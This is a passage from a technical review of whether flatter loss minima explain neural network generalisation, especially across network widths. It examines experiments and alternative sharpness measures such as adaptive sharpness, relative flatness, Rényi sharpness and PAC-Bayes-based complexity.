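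A third comparison used 20 ResNet-20 networks that differed only in their random seed. Sharpness and the generalisation gap were uncorrelated across them. This is weak evidence against a link between the two, because the gap varied little (its standard deviation was 2.5 per cent of its mean) and a sample of 20 would detect a correlation of 0.6 only about four times in five.

### Lower curvature without better accuracy

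Kaur, Cohen and Lipton give more direct evidence against the premise in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They looked for training settings that lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue without improving generalisation. Most of their experiments used VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They stopped training at 99 per cent training accuracy, which avoids the largest differences in how well the networks fit the training data.

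With batches of 100 images, a higher learning rate lowered the largest eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, a higher learning rate still lowered the eigenvalue, which stayed close to 2/η as expected at the edge of stability, but past a certain point accuracy stopped improving. Across these and further runs with batches of 200, 500 and 50,000, the benefit of a high learning rate faded gradually as the batches grew.

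Kaur and colleagues then raised the learning rate and the batch size together, keeping their ratio fixed. For example, they compared a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.005 with a batch size of 500 and a learning rate of 0.025. Both settings gave similar test accuracy, but the one with the higher learning rate had the lower eigenvalue. In this range, accuracy depended on the ratio and curvature depended largely on the learning rate, so they could change the curvature with little effect on accuracy.

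SAM showed the same split. With small batches, a larger ρ lowered the eigenvalue and improved accuracy. With batches of 5,000, it lowered the eigenvalue just as reliably, but accuracy fell slightly. With batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs using statistics from the current batch, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes, though this result comes from only one run per setting.

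In a small network trained on pictures of clothing, dropout improved accuracy slightly when it switched off up to 20 per cent of the units. Switching off 70 per cent gave a lower eigenvalue than switching off 10 per cent, but worse accuracy. Batch normalisation improved accuracy at high learning rates, while the eigenvalue hardly changed.

These results are strong evidence against the largest eigenvalue as a cause of generalisation. Kaur and colleagues point out that the results don't necessarily apply to other measures, such as the trace. This matters for the argument about width, because the largest eigenvalue was one of the measures that did not rise with width in the ResNet18 experiment. The measures that did rise add noise to every weight, and these experiments did not test them.

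### A flattest network that only memorises

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, proved for small networks that even an ideal flatness-seeking method can fail. In their task, each input is d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and train on squared error, and sharpness is measured by the trace of the Hessian.

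For a network that fits its n training examples exactly, the trace equals 2/n times the sum, over the examples, of the squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If d = 30 and only one hidden unit is active on a given example, with activation h and output weight v, the slope of the output along v is h. The slopes along the 30 input weights and the constant term are each v or −v, because the inputs are all 1 or −1. The squared length is therefore h² + 31v². Fitting the label requires hv to be 1 or −1, so the squared length is at least 2√31, or about 11.1, which it reaches when h is about 2.36 and |v| is about 0.42. Using several active units can't lower it further, so the smallest possible trace is about 22.3.

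One way to reach this minimum is to give each training example its own hidden unit. The unit's input weights are the example multiplied by 2.36, and its constant term is −29 × 2.36. For that example, the weighted sum of the inputs is 30 × 2.36, so the activation is 2.36. Any other input differs in at least one place, so its weighted sum is at most 28 × 2.36 and the ReLU outputs zero. An output weight of 0.42 or −0.42 then gives the correct label.

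With 100 training examples, this network is right on those 100 inputs and outputs zero, which is neither label, on the other roughly one billion possible inputs. No network that fits the data has a smaller trace.

A much better network, correct on every input, is exactly as flat. It uses four units, one for each combination of signs in the first two inputs. The unit for two positive signs computes 2.36 × (x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 2.36 when both are positive and at most zero otherwise. Exactly one unit is active on any input, with an activation of 2.36 and an output weight of magnitude 0.42, so the trace is again 22.3. Harwani's two hand-built networks for modular addition illustrate the same point, but the two networks here are also the flattest that exist for their task.

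The rule needs only four units, while the memorising network needs one for each training example. In this task, widening the hidden layer to 100 units therefore makes possible a solution that is as flat as possible but useless on new data.

Small changes to the architecture alter the result:

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without constant terms | Yes | Yes |
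| With constant terms | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Constant terms matter because the memorising network needs units that stay off for almost every input. For any input x, a unit without a constant term is active on either x or −x, unless its weighted sum is exactly zero, so it can't single out one example. For networks without constant terms, Wen and colleagues proved that the test error of the flattest solutions shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n.

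The experiments used SAM with one example per update, because theory indicates that this version favours a small trace. With constant terms, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance started to decline after 4,000 epochs.

Layer normalisation, in the simplified form used here, divides the hidden activations by their length. Memorising and rule-learning networks can again be equally flat, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Flatness can't explain why SAM found one of two equally flat solutions rather than the other, so some other effect of SAM must have made the difference. SAM's accuracy gains are therefore less direct evidence that flatter minima generalise better than they first appear to be.

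### Transformers and the learning rate

Most of the evidence for flatness comes from convolutional networks on small images. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) covers larger models and uses magnitude-aware sharpness, so rescaling a network can't distort the results. It compares only networks with the same architecture, width and depth, on the grounds that networks of different shapes have different loss landscapes. It therefore tests sharpness with width held fixed.

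One set consists of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, and where it was negative, flatter networks tended to do worse. Another set consists of 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, almost all tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary test images. On sketches, artistic renderings and deliberately difficult photographs, the sharper versions did consistently better.

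The learning rate explains much of that reversal. In the tuned CLIP models, higher learning rates led to flatter minima but also to higher error, because they caused larger changes to the pretrained features that made the model robust to unusual images.

A third set contained 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs and differing only in their random seed. Their error on one group of test sentences designed to expose shortcuts ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, but its correlation with sharpness did not exceed 0.04.

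To find out whether transformers, larger datasets or incomplete training caused the failures, the researchers returned to CIFAR-10. They trained 200 ResNet18 networks and 200 vision transformers and kept those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same image alterations, sharper networks clearly had higher test error. Pooling the groups reduced the correlation between sharpness and test error to 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. Among the transformers, the correlation was weak even within groups, and for one version it was −0.68.

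The groups of similar ResNets are the study's best support for the premise, but they may add little to the earlier evidence. Within a group, sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate. The researchers argue that learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay all control the amount of noise in the training steps. On this view, the low-pass filter measure's near-perfect scores for batch size and momentum are closer to one finding than two.

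They also studied a simple model that shows why no single measure works for all data. It predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, where each weight β is the product of two trainable numbers. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness of a solution equals the sum of the sizes of the βs, and the worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. Suppose two solutions fit the same data, one with β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other with β = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The sums are 1 and 1.6, and the largest values are 1 and 0.4, so the first solution is flatter by the average-case measure and the second by the worst-case measure. The sum is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the largest value is better when all of them matter about equally. When the researchers trained 200 such models on a problem in which 90 per cent of the inputs were irrelevant, even the sum, the right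 measure for that problem, reached a correlation of only about 0.8 with the test loss.

### Sharper networks that do better

When Mason-Williams and colleagues compared average results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the networks that generalised best were usually the sharper ones, as measured by the Fisher–Rao norm.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generalisation gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
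| Plain | 72.0 | 28.1 | 0.032 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0.107 |
| Altered images | 88.6 | 10.4 | 3.94 |
| Altered images and SAM | 90.8 | 6.9 | 5.57 |

The norm rises about 170-fold from top to bottom, while the gap falls to a quarter of its size. The networks come in the same order on a second measure, which does not change when one layer is rescaled against another. The networks trained with better methods were also better calibrated and more accurate on corrupted images. Mason-Williams and colleagues take sharpness to reflect the complexity of the function a network has learnt, so a sharper minimum may belong to a more complex and more useful function.

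But these networks did not fit their training data equally well. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of about 100 per cent for the plain network and 97.7 per cent for the one trained with altered images and SAM. The plain network was probably extremely confident about its training images, which would make its Fisher–Rao norm small, because the norm shrinks towards zero with the loss. Lion's minima looked flat for the same reason. The table therefore shows that a network can score as flat and still generalise badly, but it does not provide the comparison at equal training loss that the premise requires.

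This may also explain an apparent contradiction about SAM. Kaur and colleagues stopped at a fixed training accuracy and found that SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave every network the same training budget and found that SAM usually raised their sharpness measures on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, SAM lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427 as test accuracy rose from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent.

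They avoided the problem of unequal fit in a smaller experiment, where networks learned to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. They moved the rings closer together and trained 100 networks at each distance. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but average sharpness rose as the distance shrank. Sharpness alone is therefore not a sign of memorisation. However, each distance is a new problem with its own data, and the premise is about two solutions to the same problem.

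More training data can also lead to sharper minima. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares networks trained on a small part of a dataset with networks trained on more of it. To estimate the volume of the basin around each network, the researchers moved its weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss on the small part passed a threshold (0.1 for the image datasets). On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and two artificial tasks, the networks trained on more data had smaller basins, and so sharper minima by this measure, but much higher test accuracy.

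Volume differences are enormous in this setting, because a basin that is half as wide in each of N directions has 1/2^N of the volume. The researchers suggest that training on the small dataset never reaches the better networks because their basins are so small. Extra data raises the loss in the large basins that generalise badly, and training then ends in one of the smaller basins.

Extra data with wrong labels also shrank the basins, noticeably so with as few as 3 per cent more examples, but those networks generalised worse. A smaller basin can therefore result from either useful or harmful extra information, and its volume alone does not distinguish the two. When the researchers kept the data fixed and varied only the batch size, networks in larger basins had higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues would have expected.

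### What the third premise can claim

The evidence links sharper minima to worse generalisation in a fairly narrow setting, where networks have the same architecture and data, fit that data about equally well, and differ in sharpness because of the amount of noise in training. In this setting, flatter minima mostly generalise better in convolutional networks trained on small images. The experiment of Bisla and colleagues falls largely within this setting, so the premise describes their networks reasonably well as long as it refers to an association. Sharper minima do not consistently generalise worse in vision transformers, fine-tuned models, or a convolutional network without batch normalisation trained with very large batches.

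Flatness has weaker support as a cause of good generalisation than as a predictor of it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) helps most in wide networks, but Wen and colleagues found cases where it flattens a network and makes it generalise worse, and one case where flatness can't be the reason SAM helps.

The claim about width holds only if sharpness harms generalisation less than the extra width helps it. None of these studies compared the two effects, and most of them fixed the width. Shin and colleagues came close to the required experiment by recording accuracy for a grid of widths and values of ρ. A full version would train ResNet18 at 32, 48 and 64 channels with several values of ρ, stop every network at the same training loss, and record both the generalisation gap and the sharpness.

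Bisla and colleagues' explanation would have direct support if the generalisation gap rose with sharpness at every width and a sharp 64-channel network still generalised better than a flatter 32-channel one. But sharpness is hard to compare between networks of 32 and 64 channels, because different measures give different answers about which is sharper.

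## Whether a better measure removes the problem

A defender of the flat-minima idea can accept every reversed ranking so far and blame the measures of flatness. Rescaling the two-weight network multiplied its largest eigenvalue by 50 without changing its function, so a measure that changes under rescaling partly measures something that can't affect generalisation. On this view, wide networks do sit in flat minima, and a measure unaffected by rescaling would show it.

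If a better measure removes the problem, it should assign lower sharpness to whichever of two networks of different width has the smaller generalisation gap. Its value should also depend on the shape of the loss landscape, because a number that simply fell as weights were added would order most of the width pairs in the ResNet18 experiment correctly but contain no information about flatness.

### Scaling the disturbance to the weights

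The simplest correction is the magnitude-aware measure that Jiang and colleagues tested. Each weight wᵢ receives noise of standard deviation σ|wᵢ|, and the measure is 1/σ² for the largest σ that the network tolerates. In the two-weight network, relative errors a and b turn the output uv into uv(1 + a)(1 + b). For given errors, this depends only on the product uv, so weights of 1 and 1 get the same score as weights of 10 and 0.1.

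Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, did the same for the worst nearby point. Their adaptive sharpness is

max L(w + d) − L(w), over all steps d with Σᵢ (dᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

The search region is a ball stretched along the large weights and squeezed along the small ones. A second version uses a box, |dᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight. Kwon and colleagues proved that the sharpness measured in either region stays the same under a rescaling that does not change the loss, because the rescaling stretches the region by the same factors as the weights. In practice they add a small constant η to each |wᵢ| for stability, and they set it to 0.01 in training. Weights in the last layers of the normalised ResNet18s are typically 0.015 or 0.02, so η is not negligible there, and a small part of the disturbance again has a fixed size.

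The measure was tested on one architecture, WideResNet-28-2, trained on CIFAR-10 with 625 combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. Only networks with more than 99 per cent training accuracy were kept. The table gives Kendall rank correlations between the ball version of the measure and the generalisation gap.

| | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
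| All networks pooled | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size only | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate only | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay only | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout only | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Nearly all the gain comes from weight decay, the setting that acts most directly on the size of the weights. The measure may therefore also help when width varies, since width changes the typical weight size too. But every network had the same width, and Kwon and colleagues chose ρ for each measure to maximise its correlation with the generalisation gap, which inflates the correlations in both columns.

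### What the correction does to a split unit

The example of one ReLU unit split into four copies shows what adaptive sharpness can and cannot remove. The slope of the output along an input weight uⱼ is vⱼ, and multiplying it by the weight gives uⱼvⱼ, unit j's share of the output. Multiplying the slope along vⱼ by vⱼ gives the same product, so the rescaled curvature is 2 Σ (uⱼvⱼ)².

| Measure | One unit | Four units, uneven | Four units, even |
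|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Adaptive sharpness, ball (rescaled curvature) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Magnitude-aware noise, average rise in loss at σ = 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Adaptive sharpness, box (rise in loss at ρ = 0.1) | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The correction removes the extra curvature of the uneven network. But the ball and noise versions add a new distortion, because both fall as 1/N for N copies even though the function stays the same. In the noise version, independent errors in the copies partly cancel. In the ball version, a perturbation of fixed radius is spread over more weights.

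The box version avoids both faults in this example. If every weight can grow by 10 per cent, the output grows from 1 to 1.21 regardless of the number of copies.

Some magnitude-aware measures automatically favour wide networks, at least when the widening resembles copying. That could raise their width scores for a reason unrelated to flatness. It can't be the whole explanation, since Jiang and colleagues used the box for their worst-direction measure, which scored higher for width than magnitude-aware noise did.

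Magnitude-aware measures are the corrected measures tested most on width, and they do better than the originals. Their width coefficients were positive in both large studies that computed them. In the correctly labelled CIFAR-100 networks of Maddox and colleagues, scaling the noise to the weights turned a strongly negative correlation with the generalisation gap into a positive one, which is the best single piece of evidence for defenders of flatness. But these measures still misordered roughly a quarter to two fifths of the width pairs, and they failed the worst-case test of Dziugaite and colleagues, as did all the other measures. Bisla and colleagues did not include a magnitude-aware measure among their ten, so its score on the ResNet18s where the reversal appeared is unknown.

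### Relative flatness

Another approach starts from what generalisation requires and derives the measure from it. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021), split a network at one layer. Everything before the layer turns an input x into a list of m features φ(x), and the layer multiplies these by its weights w. If a table of numbers A perturbs the features, then

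w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ.

Disturbing the features in proportion to their size has the same effect as disturbing the weights in proportion to theirs. A new image that lies close to a training image in feature space is, in effect, that training image with slightly different features. So a network whose loss barely rises when its weights are disturbed in this way should also do well on such images.

The resulting measure is

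κ = Σ over s, t of (wₛ · wₜ) × trace of Hₛₜ,

where wₛ is the row of weights feeding output s of the layer and Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian for rows s and t. With a single output this is the squared length of the weights times the trace. Rescaling whole layers leaves it unchanged.

The argument requires that the training set represent the data well in feature space and that the correct label not change within a small neighbourhood of each training example. Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition on artificial data with two classes, drawing 100 datasets of 500 points at each degree of separation between the classes. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap grew with the separation, and there was no correlation when labels were not locally constant.

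For the output layer of the split-unit example, κ is 1 in all three networks, which is better than the ball version of adaptive sharpness. But κ is 1 only when the copies share the output weight equally. Two copies with output weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a κ of 1.64.

The theory is less helpful with width. Its estimate of the gap is proportional to κ/m, and m is the number of features, which is the width of the layer. Two networks with equal κ and different widths therefore get different estimates. The full bound also contains the factor

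(number of training examples)^(−2/(4 + m)),

which hardly shrinks in a wide layer. With 50,000 examples it is about 0.92 for the 256 features that enter the last layer of a width-32 ResNet18, and 0.96 for the 512 features at width 64. The bound also has constants that depend on how the features are distributed, and these will differ between the two networks.

The test on real images used 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights, learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers. Relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap better than the trace, the weight norm, a PAC-Bayes measure and the Fisher–Rao norm, which came last. But the Fisher–Rao norm was one of the best measures Kim and colleagues tried across widths. How well a measure does at a fixed width is evidently a poor guide to how well it does across widths, and this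 test did not vary the width of LeNet5.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the unevenness of the Hessian's eigenvalues matters for generalisation and their overall size does not. They divide each eigenvalue λᵢ by the trace, so that the results pᵢ add up to 1 like probabilities, and define

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − α)) ln Σ pᵢ^α.

The number α sets how much the largest eigenvalues count. The suggested value is 0.5 when the eigenvalues form several separate clusters and 1.5 when there is one group of large eigenvalues and the rest are near zero. The measure reaches its maximum of 0 when all the curvature lies in one direction, and it falls to −ln n when n directions curve equally.

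Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 does not change the measure, so rescaling a layer does not affect it. But this also means that a valley a hundred times steeper in every direction counts as equally flat, which is far from what Hochreiter and Schmidhuber meant by flatness. The proofs get this invariance by treating the trace as an arbitrary constant, on the grounds that rescaling can set it to any value.

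Rényi sharpness also depends on width by construction, since its lowest possible value falls as weights are added. In the invented spectra used earlier to explain the rise of the low-pass filter measure, the two networks differ only in how many tiny eigenvalues they have, which makes the wide one twice as sharp by the trace. By Rényi sharpness the wide network is flatter, at −15.9 against −13.8 for the narrow one when α = 0.5, and −8.1 against −5.9 when α = 1.5. A defender of flatness would want this ranking, but the extra tiny eigenvalues alone produce it.

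In experiments with ResNets and a small vision transformer on three image datasets, Rényi sharpness had the strongest rank correlation with the generalisation gap of all the measures compared. This evidence is weaker because Zhang, Sun and Liu tried several values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, although their rule for choosing α in advance agreed with the best value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. They also compared networks only within one architecture, noting that earlier studies varied width or depth, so the measure has yet to be tested across networks of different widths.

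### Joining sharpness to size

A second reply concedes that sharpness alone can't do the job. Neyshabur and colleagues made this argument in 2017, from a version of the PAC-Bayes bound that separates three terms:

average test loss ≤ training loss + average rise in loss under noise + 4√( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / m ).

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and the other symbols are those of the earlier PAC-Bayes bound. The middle term is sharpness, which does not control generalisation by itself. With small enough noise, sharpness is close to zero for every network, whether or not it generalises well, but the last term is then very large. Because both terms matter, they proposed plotting one against the other as the noise varies. Each network gives a curve, and a lower curve should mean better generalisation.

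Adding the weight norm doesn't cure the rescaling problem, as the two-weight example showed. Scaling the noise to each weight does cure it, with an unexpected consequence. If the noise on weight i has standard deviation α|wᵢ|, the size term becomes

Σ wᵢ²/(2α²wᵢ²) = n/(2α²),

where n is the number of weights. The sizes cancel and what is left is a parameter count divided by the relative noise the network tolerates.

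With a unit split into N equal copies, the average rise in loss is about α²/N, so α² can be N times larger for the same rise. The number of weights, n, is also N times larger, so the joint measure n/(2α²) stays the same. The measure therefore cancels the automatic advantage that magnitude-aware noise gives to copies.

The cancellation is not automatic in an ordinary trained network. Going from width 32 to width 64 quadruples the number of weights in a ResNet18, so the wide network must tolerate twice the relative noise to reach the same value of the measure. A theorem in the same paper has a similar term, proportional to the number of weights, although it avoids the exponential growth with depth that weakens many other bounds. This may be why the joint measure stopped tracking test error beyond 128 hidden units in the width experiment on MNIST. That experiment tests the second reply on width,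 and it supports the reply only up to 128 units.

### Sixteen pairs of measures

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* keeps sharpness and complexity separate instead of combining them in a fixed formula, and tests each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures.

All four sharpness measures are magnitude-aware. Two are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after multiplying each row and column by the corresponding weight's size. The other two are their finite-scale versions, which measure how much the loss changes after a sizeable step. The main results use σ = 0.5, so the noise on a weight is half as large as the weight.

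The complexity measures are:

- the weight norm;
- the path norm;
- the spectral norm product, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input;
- the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average score.

The function norm doesn't involve the weights at all, so neither rescaling a network nor splitting its units can change it.

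To score a pair of measures, one of flatness and one of complexity, the researchers compare two networks where one is both flatter and less complex. The flatter, less complex network should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these comparisons in which it has the larger gap, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers trained 590 networks in 12 settings and analysed the 455 whose training loss was at most 0.01. The table gives contradiction rates in per cent for three of the sixteen pairs of measures.

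| Networks | Trace, weight norm | Finite-scale trace, weight norm | Finite-scale trace, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| All four of the above pooled | 65.6 | 29.9 | 2.1 |
| WideResNet | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0 | 40.0 | 31.3 |
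| Vision transformer | 39.8 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation | 24.5 | 39.5 | 12.8 |

The first five rows are for CIFAR-10 and the rest are for CIFAR-100. The transformers were trained with the AdamW optimiser and the other networks with ordinary gradient descent. When the researchers retrained the four CIFAR-10 architectures with AdamW, the pair in the last column had rates of 3.6 to 6.7 per cent.

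Looking further from the minimum made a much larger difference than choosing between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. In the ResNet18s without batch normalisation, for example, it cut the rate of wrongly ordered pairs from 49.5 to 3.4 per cent. Distance from the minimum may therefore also help explain why the trace and the low-pass filter measure disagree on width. The clear failure was the WideResNet without batch normalisation, where none of the sixteen pairs got below 27.7 per cent and the function norm alone put 29.1 per cent of all pairs in the wrong order.

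These contradiction rates are impressively low, but they leave out every pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex. For the ResNet18s trained with gradient descent, the finite-scale trace alone orders 13.3 per cent of all pairs wrongly and the function norm alone 25.7 per cent. Given the joint contradiction rate of 1.5 per cent, the two measures must disagree on about 37 per cent of pairs. The joint test makes no prediction for those pairs and orders about 62 per cent of all pairs correctly, compared with 87 per cent for the finite-scale trace alone. In the pool of four architectures, the two measures disagree on about 46 per cent of pairs.

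This gap in coverage is serious for width, because the claim under discussion compares a large network in a sharp minimum with a small one in a flatter minimum. If the large network has the smaller size measure, the two-number test can't predict which will generalise better. A prediction would need a rule for weighing one number against the other, which the paper deliberately avoids.

The function norm may also succeed partly because the researchers compute the gap as test loss minus training loss. A network with larger output scores is more confident, and confidence widens a gap computed from the loss, as it did for Lion.

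Within each architecture, the researchers varied learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, but not width. The pooled rows compare networks of different sizes, but those networks also differ in architecture, so a low rate there is suggestive at best. Someone could use the same code to run the test on a set of widths, which would be most worthwhile for the function norm.

### Measures that move when the network does not

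*Position*, by Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis, raises an objection that applies to both replies. Small changes to training that barely affect a network's performance can completely change a measure's value, and Zhang and Louis call such measures fragile.

The main example is the path norm, measured on ResNet-50 networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With gradient descent and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 50,000 images. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

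The path norm kept changing after training accuracy reached 100 per cent, falling slowly with gradient descent and rising about a hundredfold with Adam. This matters when comparing widths because the path norm was among the best predictors across widths in the networks of Maddox and colleagues. A wide and a narrow network reach a given loss after different amounts of training, so a measure that changes with training time can rank them by how long they trained.

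Zhang and Louis also prove that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, training with a fixed learning rate and training with an exponentially increasing one produce the same function at every step. The weights end up at very different sizes, so measures that depend on weight size also end up very different. Magnitude-aware sharpness should be unaffected, since the networks differ only in the scale of their weights.

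A PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights' distance from a reference point is less sensitive to the choice of optimiser, but it doesn't distinguish easy datasets from hard ones. For a fixed architecture, it took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the error on CIFAR-10 is far higher and falls more slowly with extra data. The measure therefore misses a large part of what determines generalisation.

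They favour the marginal likelihood, the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. It is the sum of the prior P(f) over all functions f that fit. A relatively high marginal likelihood means that the architecture suits the data, and a PAC-Bayes bound converts it into an upper limit on the error. In their tests, the bound was close to the true error, ranked the three datasets correctly, and rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels.

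The bound doesn't describe any particular trained network, so it can't explain why small batches generalise better than large ones or why SAM helps. The calculation treats the network as a Gaussian process, which leaves out feature learning. It also relies on the infinite-width limit, as the estimates of P(f) did, so it gives networks of different widths the same value on the width test, whatever the data. This is hardly a flaw in a theory of why architectures suit datasets, but it means the method can't repair flatness as a predictor.

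### Local and global shape

Every measure above, apart from the function norm and the marginal likelihood, describes the loss landscape around one trained network. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, added information about the landscape as a whole. They trained thousands of networks, varying the model, the task and the amount and quality of the data. Besides local curvature, they measured whether a low-loss path connects two separately trained networks and how similar the networks' outputs are.

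Test accuracy was highest when low-loss paths connected the solutions, the separately trained networks resembled one another, and each was in a locally smooth region of the loss landscape. Small networks and poor data tended to produce landscapes with poorly connected solutions, where training to zero loss could reduce test accuracy.

Considering how solutions connect and how similar separately trained networks are fits the width results better than measuring curvature alone. Widening a network can improve the connections between solutions while a local measure stays the same or worsens. The similarity between separately trained networks is also closely related to the variation between runs, which shrinks with width according to Geiger and colleagues. Of the proposals, this one takes the effect of network size into account most directly.

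The global measures are also the furthest from the original idea of flatness. They need at least two trained networks for each setting, and they describe an architecture and a training procedure together, so they can't identify which of two individual networks is in the better minimum. Yang and colleagues varied network size and found that small networks fell in the unfavourable regimes. But they mapped regimes and didn't estimate a width coefficient for networks that are all well past the interpolation threshold, such as the ResNet18s of widths 32 to 64.
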